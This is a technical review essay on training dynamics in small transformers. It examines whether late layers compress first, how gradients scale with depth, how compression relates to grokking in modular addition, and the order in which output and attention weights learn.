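| 25.2 million | 8 | 14.8 | 2.3 | 84% |

The last layers of the three models are nearly alike. The models differ mostly in the first layer, where the larger ones use more directions.

The 32 combinations are not independent tests, because each network learned all eight tasks with the same weights, and one quirk of its training could produce eight of the results. It is probably fairer to say the pattern appeared in four networks out of four. That is still consistent, but the pattern could more easily be due to something these networks share.

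After a model acquired the task, its last layer remained compressed while the middle layers recovered and used more directions. Billa interprets this as the output layer first settling into a low-dimensional representation and the intermediate layers then reorganising to support it. The middle layers' later recovery is better evidence for a top-down order than the collapse itself, because it concerns change over time. If the last layer's RankMe settles by step 1,000 and the middle layers' RankMe settles thousands of steps later, the last layer stabilises first by that measure.

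However, a layer can keep changing while it stays compressed, and the last layer presumably still has to change a good deal after the collapse minimum, since the model can't yet do the hard tasks at that point. Computing the CKA between the last layer at the collapse minimum and at the end of training would test this. A high score would support Billa's interpretation, and a low one would mean that only the number of directions the layer uses had settled.

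### From "most" to "first"

The percentages in the table compare two layers at one checkpoint, not each layer with its own starting point. If the first layer of the untrained four-layer model had a RankMe of 16.4 and the last layer 3.4, both values would have halved by the time they reached 8.2 and 1.7, and neither layer would have collapsed more in relative terms. Late layers may well start lower. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, mention earlier work on deep transformers with softmax attention, in which representations collapse before any training.

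Billa's paper has no table of the step at which each layer reached its minimum. The closest evidence is an appendix that plots RankMe for every layer of the four-layer model on the three hard tasks and sorting. Billa reports that deeper layers in these curves collapse more and recover more slowly. The curves therefore support the claim that late layers compress most, and they do so beyond a single checkpoint. The timing of the recovery instead suggests a bottom-up order, since early layers recover faster and accuracy on the hard tasks improves only after the recovery. That is not enough to establish the order, because a layer that has collapsed more also has more to recover.

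Small differences in timing would also be hard to detect. The whole collapse happens within about 1,000 steps, and Billa notes that sparser checkpoints can shift the estimated minimum by a few hundred steps.

RankMe can even fall steadily with depth when every layer learns at the same rate. Suppose the embeddings of a four-layer model give the residual stream ten directions with a singular value of 1 each. Early in training, every layer learns to add the same signal along an eleventh direction, with a singular value of 5. After the first layer, the stream has one singular value of 5 and ten of 1, so its RankMe is 8.8. After the fourth layer, the largest singular value has grown to 20, and the RankMe is 4.1. Measuring what each layer adds would not show this decline, because the four additions are identical.

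### Other reasons for a low rank near the output

The tasks favour a low rank in the last layer because the final vector only has to select the next character. The first letter of a parity answer is either O or E. A model that gave every odd string one vector and every even string another would have a RankMe of at most 2 at that position. An early layer can't discard as much, because the later layers need the individual binary digits to work out the parity. Even for copying eight digits, which has 100 million possible answers, the last layer only has to select one of ten digits at a time.

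This could explain why the last layer stays compressed after the model learns a task. It does not fully explain the early collapse, since a model that can't yet do the task can't be grouping inputs by their correct answers. It also does not explain why RankMe reaches about 2 on modular arithmetic, where the next character can be any of ten digits.

Billa suggests that the value of 2 reflects the structure of modular arithmetic. Remainders repeat in a cycle, so a network can place them on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Points spaced evenly around a circle have two equal singular values, which gives an effective rank of exactly 2. But the collapse ends by about step 1,000, and the models acquired modular arithmetic at level 3 only between steps 5,800 and 16,000. For Billa's explanation to hold, the circle would have to appear long before the models could use it.

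Vectors that don't form a circle can also have a RankMe of about 2. If one direction has 87% of the total of the singular values and ten others have 1.3% each, the RankMe is 1.99. The large direction might be a vector that the model adds to every input, and the ten small ones could still distinguish the inputs. To tell the two cases apart, one would have to look at the singular values or plot the vectors to see whether they form a circle.

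Gopalani and Hu's experiments suggest what the large direction might be. They trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, modulo 17. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of the tokens in the model's output were the same as the next one. The vectors for different output positions became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither effect was present before training. In models with more layers, the vectors became more alike at every intermediate layer, to varying degrees.

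To find the cause, they also multiplied the attention to the relevant positions by ten from the start of training. The similarity then peaked at only about 0.6, and the model learned the task sooner. When they gave the model its final attention weights and embeddings and trained only the rest, the plateau almost disappeared. Starting with the final feed-forward weights did not help. In this model, then, the collapse persists while the model has not yet learned to attend to the right inputs, and during that time it produces nearly the same output everywhere. If Billa's models behave similarly, a low rank near the output early in training is a sign of what the network can't yet do, and it would be odd to describe it as the last layer learning first.

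### What the probes could read

Billa argues that the collapse is specific to the task and supports this with linear probes. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, a probe on the model's vectors could predict output characters much better than the model could produce whole answers. For two-digit addition in the 7.4-million-parameter model, the probe scored 80% and the model 29%. For reversing five digits, the scores were 70% and 0%.

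Part of this gap arises because the probe gets credit for each correct character, while the model has to get the whole answer right. If each of five digits were independently correct 70% of the time, the whole answer would be correct only 17% of the time. For parity, the letters after the first are predictable, so a probe that guessed between O and E and completed the word would get 86% of characters right. The reported scores of 87% to 94% are not much better than that if Billa scored the probe on every character. Billa does point out that some probes score highly even on an untrained model.

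The comparison between layers comes only from the smallest model, which has two layers. For addition, multiplication and sorting, the probe on its second layer improved 3 to 11 times as much as the probe on its first. Billa notes that RankMe also collapses most in the deeper layers, but that result comes from the larger models, since the two-layer model is not among the 32 combinations. The second layer also has the usual advantage of late layers in probe comparisons, and a two-layer model can't show whether a change moves down through a network layer by layer.

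A layer can collapse strongly and still be probed successfully, because RankMe depends mostly on the largest directions and the useful information may be in the small ones. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* tested this on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using multiple-choice science questions. Removing the ten largest directions raised accuracy from 83.8% to 84.9%. Keeping only those ten lowered it to 22.5%, about what guessing among four options would give. So a late layer's low RankMe is weak evidence about how much it has learned.

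### Freezing one of two layers

Billa also tried to test the order directly by freezing one layer of the two-layer model for the first 1,000 steps, a period that includes the collapse. The table gives the step at which the model acquired each task at level 3.

| Task | Input layer frozen | Output layer frozen | No freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1,200 (+400) | 1,300 (+500) | 800 |
| Reverse | 1,100 (+400) | 1,500 (+800) | 700 |
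| Compare | 600 (+300) | 900 (+600) | 300 |
| Parity | 300 (−700) | 2,500 (+1,500) | 1,000 |
| Sort | 1,700 (−100) | 2,000 (+200) | 1,800 |
| Add | 11,500 (−8,000) | 33,500 (+14,000) | 19,500 |
| Modular arithmetic | 18,500 (+2,500) | 16,500 (+500) | 16,000 |
| Multiply | not acquired | 84,000 | not acquired |

This seems to favour the output layer. Freezing it delayed all seven tasks that have a baseline, and six of them took longer to learn with the output layer frozen than with the input layer frozen. The reverse was true for modular arithmetic. The difference was largest for three-digit addition, which was learned 14,000 steps later with the output layer frozen and 8,000 steps sooner with the input layer frozen.

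The addition result did not replicate. When Billa repeated the experiment with another seed, freezing either layer delayed addition. The six-layer model also showed no consistent difference between the two layers. Results vary widely even without freezing. The baseline for three-digit addition is 19,500 steps here, but the paper's main table gives 7,500 for a model of the same size. That 12,000-step gap is nearly as large as the supposed effect of freezing the output layer.

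The two baselines give a standard deviation of about 8,500 steps, though two are too few for a good estimate. With that much variation, it would take around 23 runs per condition for an average difference of 5,000 steps to exceed two standard errors. Billa draws no causal conclusion from the experiment, which seems right.

### Gradient size at each depth

Billa explains the top-down pattern by gradient proximity, which assumes that the layers near the output receive the strongest gradient. Billa cites the two-layer model's probe results in support, but direct measurements in other pre-norm transformers mostly contradict this assumption.

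*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* explains why the position of normalisation matters. In a pre-norm model, every layer adds to the residual stream and nothing shrinks it again until the end. At the start of training, the expected squared length of a token's vector after l layers is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d, where d is the width of the stream. The final normalisation divides by this length before the model makes its prediction, and it reduces the gradients in the same proportion. For a model with L layers, the gradient of the last feed-forward matrix is then at most of the order of

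d √(ln d / L)

In a post-norm model the bound is d √(ln d), which does not depend on L. The paper tested this in translation models with 6 to 14 layers in each half. The gradient norm of the last feed-forward matrix stayed at about 1.6 in post-norm models regardless of depth, but decreased with depth in pre-norm models. Being next to the loss therefore gives a layer no particular advantage in a pre-norm model.

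These results describe the start of training. Soon afterwards, gradients in pre-norm models seem to be larger in the early layers. *NormFormer* found this in a 12-layer language model, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) found it in a looped language model, which passes its input through one block of 24 layers repeatedly. On the second pass, the gradient norm fell about eightfold from the first layer to the last, equivalent to the gradient growing 9–10% with each layer back from the output.

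*Controllable AI* (2026) attributes this to the way gradients flow in a pre-norm model. Each layer receives a gradient directly through the residual stream, plus contributions through every later layer. Earlier layers have more layers after them, so they receive more gradient. The paper also suggests that pre-norm training leaves the late layers undertrained. As a symptom, it cites the finding that removing many deep layers from a trained model, though not the final few, reduces performance only slightly.

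Gradient proximity does describe some post-norm models. *Closing the Loop* found that in the post-norm version of its looped model, gradients in the first 23 layers were 5 to 16 orders of magnitude smaller than in the last layer, so the model trained almost as if it had a single layer. But Billa's models and Pythia are pre-norm.

The optimiser also matters. AdamW, the usual member of the Adam family, keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. Apart from a small shrinkage of the weights, each step is

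−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. If all of a layer's gradients become eight times larger, m and √v both become eight times larger and the step stays the same. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, confirmed this in an 18-layer pre-norm encoder, the half of a translation model that reads the source text. The attention gradients differed between layers, but with an adaptive optimiser the weights changed by similar amounts from one pass through the data to the next.

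A version of the gradient-proximity explanation based on how consistent gradients are might still hold. The ratio m/√v depends on this consistency. A weight whose gradient is always 0.1 has a ratio of 1. If the gradient switches at random between 3 and −1, its average is 1 and its root mean square is 2.24, so the ratio is only about 0.45. The first weight moves more than twice as fast, even though its gradients are at least ten times smaller. Layers near the output could have more consistent gradients early in training, because their gradients pass through few other layers that are still nearly random. One could test this by recording the average of |m|/√v for each layer during the first 1,000 steps. If the ratio were no higher in the late layers, the gradient-proximity explanation would have little support left.

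### The same collapse in larger language models

The collapse also occurs in larger language models. Billa measured RankMe in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using prompts from seven benchmarks. RankMe fell by 50% to 90% from step 0 to a low point at steps 32 to 256, then partly recovered. Billa gives no layer-by-layer results for Pythia, so the evidence for the top-down pattern comes only from the small models.

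*Tracing the Representation Geometry* reported an early collapse in Pythia and OLMo-2 before Billa did, and followed the models through the rest of pretraining. In the first phase, while the learning rate is still increasing, RankMe falls rapidly and the models produce repetitive text. RankMe then doubles or triples as the models' predictions come to match how often short phrases occur in their training data. In the last phase, RankMe declines again, and the models improve most at answering factual questions.

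The paper mainly uses the last layer, and justifies this with the finding that intermediate layers go through the same three phases. If the collapse moved down through the layers slowly, the phases would start later in the early layers, and the paper reports no such delay. But a delay shorter than the interval between checkpoints would not show up. The result doesn't contradict Billa's finding that late layers compress most, since layers can go through the same phases at the same time and reach different minimum values.

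The RankMe values in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Billa computes them from singular values, while *Tracing the Representation Geometry* uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values when the data are centred. Squaring gives more weight to the directions with the largest singular values. If each singular value is half the one before, Billa's version approaches 4 and the other approaches 2.1.

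The same paper reproduces the three phases in a much simpler model, which has some bearing on the order of learning. The model consists of a matrix of features, F, with one row per example, and a matrix of output weights, W. Its predictions are FW passed through a softmax. If A is the matrix of prediction errors, gradient descent changes the two as follows:

dF/dt = −η A Wᵀ

dW/dt = −η Fᵀ A

These equations imply that FᵀF and WWᵀ always change at the same rate. If they start equal, they stay equal, so the features and the output weights have the same singular values throughout training. Their effective ranks are therefore also equal, and neither compresses before the other, even though only the output weights are next to the loss.

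If FᵀF and WWᵀ start out different, their difference stays constant, and whichever of F and W starts smaller tends to have the larger initial gradient, as in the model with two weights w₁ and w₂. The equations leave out a real transformer's attention, normalisation and adaptive optimiser. But they show that a network can collapse, expand and compress again without any top-down order, and that the starting size of the weights can determine which layer changes first.

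## Modular addition: late compression and the effect of freezing an early layer

Billa's models saw newly generated examples throughout training, so they had no fixed set of answers to memorise. A model that sees the same small set of examples repeatedly can fit them long before it can answer new questions. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022. Grokking separates memorising from generalising by thousands of steps, so researchers can use it to test which of the two coincides with compression in the late layers.

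In modular addition, the standard example, the model receives two numbers from 0 to 96 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. All 30 models fitted their training pairs within 250 steps, and 29 later grokked, reaching 95% accuracy on the test pairs between steps 6,500 and 21,000.

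### Why a model that groks needs few directions

A model that memorises can treat every pair as a separate fact. The solution that generalises uses a circle, as Billa suggested, with 97 at the same point as 0. It represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/97 for some whole number k, and combines two numbers with the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The wrap-around then happens automatically. Each frequency takes up two directions, a cosine and a sine. The embeddings in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers used about four frequencies, so they should need about eight directions. On average, 7.7 directions of the embedding matrix were enough to keep 99% of the test accuracy.

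In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) attribute the delay before grokking to the readout (the final linear layer) fitting the training examples quickly while the encoder (everything before it) improves slowly. This would be a top-down order in a limited sense, since the readout would be first only at memorising. The evidence about the encoder is fairly direct. Between 5% and 50% of its eventual improvement on test examples, measured by how easily a linear classifier could separate the answers, came before test accuracy rose sharply. The evidence about the readout is weaker because it rests on how well the encoder's vectors match the labels on training and test examples, and doesn't use the readout's own weights.

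### Late layers compress more during grokking

In an undergraduate thesis at Dartmouth, *Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, Kang (2026) tracked the effective rank of the residual stream through the attention and feed-forward blocks of small transformers. During grokking on modular addition, the stream compressed much more in the late layers than in the early ones. This compression coincided with generalisation, whereas Billa's models showed the same depth pattern well before they could do the hard tasks.

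How much the models relied on attention and on feed-forward blocks depended on the task. Kang also trained models on key-value retrieval, in which a model has to return the value that belongs to a given key. Attention was largely sufficient for this task, as one might expect, since attention matches queries to keys and copies values. Modular addition relied heavily on both attention and the feed-forward blocks, possibly because the identity above needs products such as cos(wa) cos(wb). With fixed attention weights, a head can only add the vectors for a and b, but a nonlinear function can supply the products. For example, squaring x + y produces the term 2xy.

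Attention and feed-forward blocks can also change the effective rank in opposite directions within a layer. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the stream before and after each block in two trained language models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the models' bottleneck, attention raised the effective rank by 5.4% on average and the feed-forward block lowered it by 6.6%. The directions were the same in both models on all three question sets. Together, the two blocks lowered the rank by less than 2%, so measuring only once per layer would hide most of the change each block made. The measurements cover only one depth in trained models, so the pattern may not hold at other depths or earlier in training.

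### An early fall in rank and a sharp drop at the transition

Kang's result doesn't show whether compression causes generalisation or only accompanies it. Mehendale and Chopra tested this in their one-layer transformers, which can't show a pattern across depth. They measured the rank of weight matrices rather than of the residual stream. Their main measure, the effective rank of W_in (the first matrix of the feed-forward block), fell at two separate times.

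The early fall in effective rank comes mainly from weight decay and has little to do with grokking. The optimiser's weight decay multiplied every weight by 0.999 at each step, so any part of the weights that the gradient did not maintain shrank to 2% of its initial size by step 4,000. Random initial weights are spread over all directions, so their decay alone lowers the effective rank. For example, if a matrix has ten singular values of 1 and the gradient maintains only two, the effective rank drops from 10 to 2.9 when the other eight have shrunk to 0.02, although the learned part is unchanged. In the transformers, the effective rank of W_in fell to about 60% of its starting value and then levelled off.

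The sharp drop came after the onset of grokking, which Mehendale and Chopra define as the first step with 95% test accuracy. Across the 29 seeds, the drop was steepest an average of 905 steps after the onset, with a standard deviation of 506, and the correlation between the two times was 0.99. The timing of the drop varied by thousands of steps between runs, even though every run had memorised its training pairs by step 250, which suggests that memorising did not set it off. Mehendale and Chopra defined the timing measure on the first 15 seeds, and the 15 they trained afterwards gave nearly the same lag, 850 steps.

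The sharp compression started about 1,900 steps before the onset of grokking, when test accuracy averaged 34%, and 63% of the drop in rank came after the onset. In 28 of the 29 seeds, it started after test accuracy had first reached 10%. The start is defined here as the point when the rank was falling at a fifth of its peak rate or faster, so a slower decline could have begun earlier. But Chou and colleagues found that learning also begins before it shows up in accuracy, so an earlier start to the compression would not necessarily put it ahead of the learning.

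### Models that memorise without generalising

Networks trained on random labels are a useful control because they can memorise the answers but have no rule to discover. Mehendale and Chopra ran this control on a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. The effective rank of its first weight matrix fell by 1.1% with random labels and by 10.5% in networks that grokked.

For the transformer, they used seven runs that memorised the real answers but never grokked. After step 4,000, the effective rank of W_in fell by 15–23% in these runs, compared with 60% in those that grokked. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which itself affects rank, so only one is a like-for-like control. The comparison between runs with the same weight decay at the same step is more convincing. This table gives the average number of directions that carry 99% of the sum of squared singular values in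 W_in:

| Step | Grokking runs, before their onset | Grokking runs, after their onset | The run that never grokked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 77 | 43 | 84 |
| 12,500 | 72 | 32 | 86 |
| 15,000 | 67 | 22 | 81 |

At step 15,000, the models that had grokked used about a third as many directions as those that had not yet grokked. All of them had trained for equally long with the same weight decay, so time and weight decay alone can't explain the sharp drop.

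Whether most of the compression comes before or after grokking depends partly on whether one counts the early fall. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) reports that in a transformer without layer normalisation, 87% of the embedding's total compression had happened by the time the model grokked. Truong counts from the random starting weights. On that basis, the figure for Mehendale and Chopra's embeddings is 78%, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

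When Truong added only layer normalisation, the share fell from 87% to 25%. The experiment used few seeds, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but most of the compression in a normalised transformer may come after it has generalised. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) found that the subspace modular-addition transformers need for the task is small at grokking but later grows, as the model spreads the same computation over many redundant directions. Comparing layers only at grokking could therefore give a different depth pattern from comparing them at the end of training.

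### Imposing low rank from the start

If low rank caused generalisation, a model with low-rank weights from the start should grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product, W = AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows, so the rank of W can't exceed r. This also changes how the matrix learns, so the proper control is a product with r large enough not to limit the rank. The table shows five runs for each setting. The average onset includes only the runs that grokked within 25,000 steps.

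| Highest rank allowed | W_in: runs that grokked | W_in: average onset | Embedding: runs that grokked | Embedding: average onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (control) | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | – |

The final solution needs only about 13 directions in W_in and 8 in the embedding, so most of these limits leave room for it, but they did not help. Limiting W_in to 32 directions made almost no difference, and tighter limits stopped some runs from grokking. Limiting the embedding prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. The few early averages in the table are not good evidence of a speed-up, because they leave out the runs that failed. There were also only five runs per setting, and the better result with an embedding limit of 24 than with 32 is probably due to chance.

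The control matters even more in the simpler network. With a limit of 64, it grokked at step 2,450, about five times sooner than the ordinary network, which took about 12,500 steps. But the product form without a limit grokked at about step 1,700, so the limit delayed grokking.

These experiments show that imposing low rank early does not bring generalisation forward, but they leave open whether a model could generalise without compressing at the transition. The simpler network provides some evidence that it could. Its effective rank was close to its maximum when it grokked, and began to fall only about 6,400 steps later. With ten times the usual weight decay it still grokked, and its effective rank then fell by just 0.5%. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is "a signature of grokking rather than its cause". That seems right for the rank of weight matrices, but it is less certain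 for Kang's measure, since a full-rank matrix can still produce a low-rank representation if its inputs vary along only a few directions.

### Grokking with layer 0 frozen

Kang also froze layer 0, the first layer of the transformer, so that it could not learn to compress the residual stream. The model still grokked, and the compression moved to later layers. Compression in layer 0 is therefore not necessary for generalisation. Billa, by contrast, used freezing to measure delays in learning.

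We would expect this move if compression is a by-product of generalising. Once a model has found the circular solution, it no longer needs the directions it used for memorising, and any layer that is still learning can drop them. How much each layer compresses would then depend on which other layers can change. Late compression would reflect how the computation happened to be divided among the layers of a particular network rather than a fixed role of its late layers.

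Kang's ablation experiments support the same conclusion. Ablation removes a block's contribution from a trained model, which cannot then adapt, while freezing a layer during training lets the other layers compensate. Accuracy depended on a few particular blocks in key-value retrieval, but no block stood out strongly in modular addition, so the computation apparently did not have to happen in any one block.

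A much deeper network gives another reason to doubt that late layers have a special role in this task, because its early layers were important too. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) trained a 48-layer model on modular arithmetic and measured how much each attention head affected the output. After grokking, the important heads were concentrated in layers 0–15 and 32–47, and skipping a block of layers between them hardly changed the accuracy. One layer is enough for modular addition, so a 48-layer model can distribute the computation in many ways.

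However, freezing layer 0 is a fairly weak test of whether compression can move between layers. The late layers already did most of the compressing, so only a small share had to move, and it moved towards them. Freezing the last layer would be more informative. If the model still grokked and an earlier layer took over the compression, compression would not have to happen next to the output. If the model failed to grok, or took far longer, the last layer would have a role that the other layers could not easily fill.

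## A one-layer transformer: output weights learn before attention

The parts of a one-layer transformer can learn at different times, even though it has no early or late layers. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) trained one to recognise whether a word contains a particular symbol. The weights that turn symbols into a prediction changed before the attention weights, because attention receives no gradient until the output weights differ from one another.

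### Why attention learns nothing while the output weights are equal

The alphabet has d symbols, and one of them, s, is the target. A word is a random string of any length, labeled y = 1 if it contains s and y = −1 otherwise. Han and Ghoshdastidar set the average length to d − 1, which makes the two labels equally common.

The model has an attention weight αₖ and an output weight βₖ for each symbol k. If symbol k occurs Cₖ times in a word, its share of the attention is

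γₖ = Cₖ exp(αₖ) / Σⱼ Cⱼ exp(αⱼ)

and the prediction is

f = Σₖ βₖγₖ − 1

The prediction is therefore the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus 1. In the ideal solution, β_s is 2, the other output weights are 0, and α_s is far larger than the other attention weights. If a word contains s, nearly all the attention goes to s, so f is close to 1. Otherwise, f is −1.

Raising αₖ increases γₖ at the rate γₖ(1 − γₖ) and reduces every other share γⱼ at the rate γⱼγₖ. The effect on the prediction is

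∂f/∂αₖ = βₖγₖ(1 − γₖ) − Σⱼ≠ₖ βⱼγⱼγₖ = γₖ(βₖ − β̄), where β̄ = Σⱼ βⱼγⱼ

More attention to symbol k changes the prediction only if βₖ differs from the average β̄. If all the output weights are equal, they all equal β̄, so the gradient is zero for every symbol in every word and attention can't learn at any learning rate.

In a word of three different symbols with uniform attention, each symbol's share is 1/3. If β = (0, 0, 0), the gradients of f with respect to α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all 0. If β = (0.3, 0, 0), then β̄ is 0.1 and the gradients are about 0.067, −0.033 and −0.033. The loss is ½(f − y)², so its gradients are these values multiplied by f − y. If the first symbol is the target, f is −0.9 and y is 1, so f − y is −1.9. Gradient descent therefore raises α₁ by 0.127 times the learning rate and lowers α₂ and α₃ by 0.063 times the learning rate each.

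The output weights can start learning before attention does, because ∂f/∂βₖ is γₖ, which is positive for every symbol in the word. If all the weights start at zero, the model initially predicts −1 for every word. This is correct for words without s, so only words with s produce an error. Each output weight then rises in proportion to its symbol's average share in those words.

The target has the largest average share. Over all words, every symbol has an average share of 1/d. But the target occurs only in the half of the words with label 1, so its average share in that half is 2/d, and the other symbols divide the rest equally. After one step with learning rate η, the output weights are

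β_s = 2η/d, and βₖ = (1 − 2/d) η/(d − 1) for every other symbol

With 50 symbols, the target's output weight has risen by 0.040η and the others by 0.020η. This difference gives attention a gradient towards the target.

### Which training orders work

Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that training only the attention weights fails for at least one target, whatever the fixed output weights are. If the target is the symbol with the smallest output weight, adding it to a word should raise the prediction from −1 to 1, but it can only lower the weighted average or leave it unchanged.

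Training only the output weights also fails for at least one target, because words vary in length. Suppose attention is uniform, only the target has a non-zero output weight, and the target occurs once in a word of m symbols. The target then receives 1/m of the attention, so a prediction of 1 requires β_s = 2m. The required weight is 4 for a two-symbol word and 200 for a hundred-symbol word, so no single weight works for both. Using d attention heads, each attending to a different symbol, would solve this, but on the order of √d heads would not be enough, at least if the output weights stay below a certain size.

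Taking one attention step from uniform attention and then training the output weights fails too, for alphabets of nine or more symbols. Each symbol's attention weight would receive some gradient if that symbol were the target. For any initial output weights, these d gradients add up to zero, so for at least one target the attention weight does not rise, and later training of the output weights can't make up for it.

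The order that works for every target is one step on the output weights, one step on the attention weights, and then training the output weights until the loss is as low as required. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that each step uses the exact average gradient over all possible words. Han and Ghoshdastidar extend it to finite samples, where on the order of d ln d words are enough for any fixed accuracy.

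The model is much simpler than a full transformer, with one head, no residual stream and no nonlinear feed-forward block. The vector α replaces the query and key matrices, and β combines the value matrix with the final linear layer. *Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and Kailkhura, 2024) analyses a less simplified model, with three separate attention matrices and a linear layer that all start from random weights. It also finds two phases, and Han and Ghoshdastidar describe the first as mainly training the output layer.

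### Joint training and other tasks

In ordinary training, which updates both sets of weights at every step, the output weights also moved first. With 50 symbols, the gap between the target's share of attention and the next largest share reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127. The output weights had already separated by step 31. But the two parts settled at about the same time, because the target's output weight overshot its ideal value and came back down as attention became concentrated. The overshoot makes sense because a small share of attention needs a large output weight to produce the right prediction.

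Han and Ghoshdastidar tried the same training orders on five other tasks:

- **OR:** the word contains at least one of two targets.
- **AND:** the word contains both targets.
- **Even pairs:** a string of a's and b's contains an even total number of the pairs ab and ba.
- **In-context bigrams:** the model has to find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it.
- **Single-location regression:** only one position in the input matters for the numerical answer.

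The table gives average results over 50 runs from random initial weights. The first five result columns show test accuracy, and the last shows test loss, where lower is better.

| Training order | Occurrence | OR | AND | Even pairs | Bigrams | Regression loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Attention only | 50% | 50% | 94% | 51% | 2% | 0.50 |
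| Output only | 86% | 85% | 75% | 50% | 16% | 0.48 |
| Attention, output | 76% | 75% | 91% | 50% | 26% | 0.43 |
| Output, attention | 100% | 78% | 87% | 50% | 100% | 0.28 |
| Output, attention, output | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 0.01 |

Training in the three-phase order matched joint training on every task except AND. The single attention step is very large, 500 times the size of an ordinary step in the occurrence task, so the experiment shows that this order can work but does not realistically represent how training proceeds.

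For AND, the model had four heads, and the attention phases had 1,250 steps instead of one. Training attention alone worked about as well as the three-phase order. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads and random output weights, some heads may favour a target from the start, so their attention weights immediately receive a useful gradient. The order may matter much less in large transformers, which have many heads and random initial weights. Under joint training, however, the output weights separated before the attention weights changed, even on AND.

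The even pairs task, which is equivalent to checking whether the first and last letters are the same, is a partial exception to this order. Under joint training, the output weights led only briefly before attention grew just as fast and finished first. The two curves are not entirely comparable, however. For attention, Han and Ghoshdastidar measured how well a linear classifier could separate the attention outputs, and for the output weights, they measured how close the weights were to the best separating direction.

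Theory predicts that the output weights lead attention only briefly on this task. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) shows that when both start at zero, the output weights on the first letter initially grow in proportion to ηt, where t is the number of steps. The paper's lower bound on the growth of the attention differences is proportional to (ηt)², which is much smaller at first but catches up quickly. Attention then stays nearly fixed, while the output weights keep growing logarithmically, which separates the two classes more widely. Part of this pattern comes from the training schedule, which gives attention a much higher learning rate in the first phase than in the second.

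An older paper, *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (Snell, Zhong and colleagues, 2021), tested what happens when a model can't learn the output mapping first. It trained LSTM models with attention to copy their input. In one version, every input was a reordering of the same 40 words. These inputs all look the same under uniform attention, so the model can't learn which input word corresponds to which output word. Some of the 20 runs failed. When the 40 words were drawn from a vocabulary of 60, different inputs contained different words, and all 20 runs succeeded. The model could represent the copying rule in both cases, so the failures support the idea that attention depends on something the output weights have already learned.

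### Small initial weights and the "outer" parameters

*From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (Chen and Luo, 2025) reports a similar order in a model with separate query, key, value and feed-forward matrices. It calls the value matrix W_V and the feed-forward matrices W₁ and W₂ the "outer" parameters because they are outside the softmax that computes attention, while W_Q and W_K are inside it. "Outer" does not mean near the output, and every layer of a deeper transformer has its own outer parameters.

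Their theory assumes very small initial weights. The attention scores are then close to zero, so attention is nearly uniform, and the nonlinear function in the feed-forward block is nearly linear. If x̄ is the average of the token vectors, the prediction is approximately

x̄ W_V W₁ W₂

The query and key matrices appear only in a correction to this expression, a term that contains the product of all five matrices. If a typical weight has size r, the gradient for a value weight is of order r² because it contains two other small weights, while the gradient for a query weight is of order r⁴ because it contains four. With r = 0.01, the query gradient is about 10,000 times smaller than the value gradient.

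In the first stage, the outer matrices grow and the rows of W_V align along a single direction, which Chen and Luo call condensation. This is compression of the weights, not of the representation. The query and key matrices barely change until the outer matrices have almost stopped turning and the loss has reached a plateau. After that, they follow

dW_Q/dt = F W_K

dW_K/dt = Fᵀ W_Q

where F depends on the data and contains the product W_V W₁ W₂. If that product were zero, F would be zero and attention could not learn, much as in Han and Ghoshdastidar's model. Each singular direction of F grows exponentially, at a rate equal to its singular value. With singular values of 2 and 1, a direction that starts level with the other is about 148 times larger by t = 5, so W_Q and W_K also approach rank 1.

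In their analysis of the second stage, Chen and Luo assume, rather than prove, that the outer matrices settle before the query and key matrices grow. They check this assumption in a one-layer model trained on artificial sequences. The outer matrices changed first, and their effective rank fell while the query and key matrices stayed almost still. The embedding and unembedding matrices were frozen, so the weights nearest the loss were not learning.

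The theory describes plain gradient descent on a two-class problem, while the experiments used AdamW to train models to predict tokens. Since AdamW largely cancels differences in gradient size, the r² and r⁴ argument does not fully explain why the order appeared in the experiments. Query and key gradients may also have been less consistent, or small enough for the constant in AdamW's denominator to matter.

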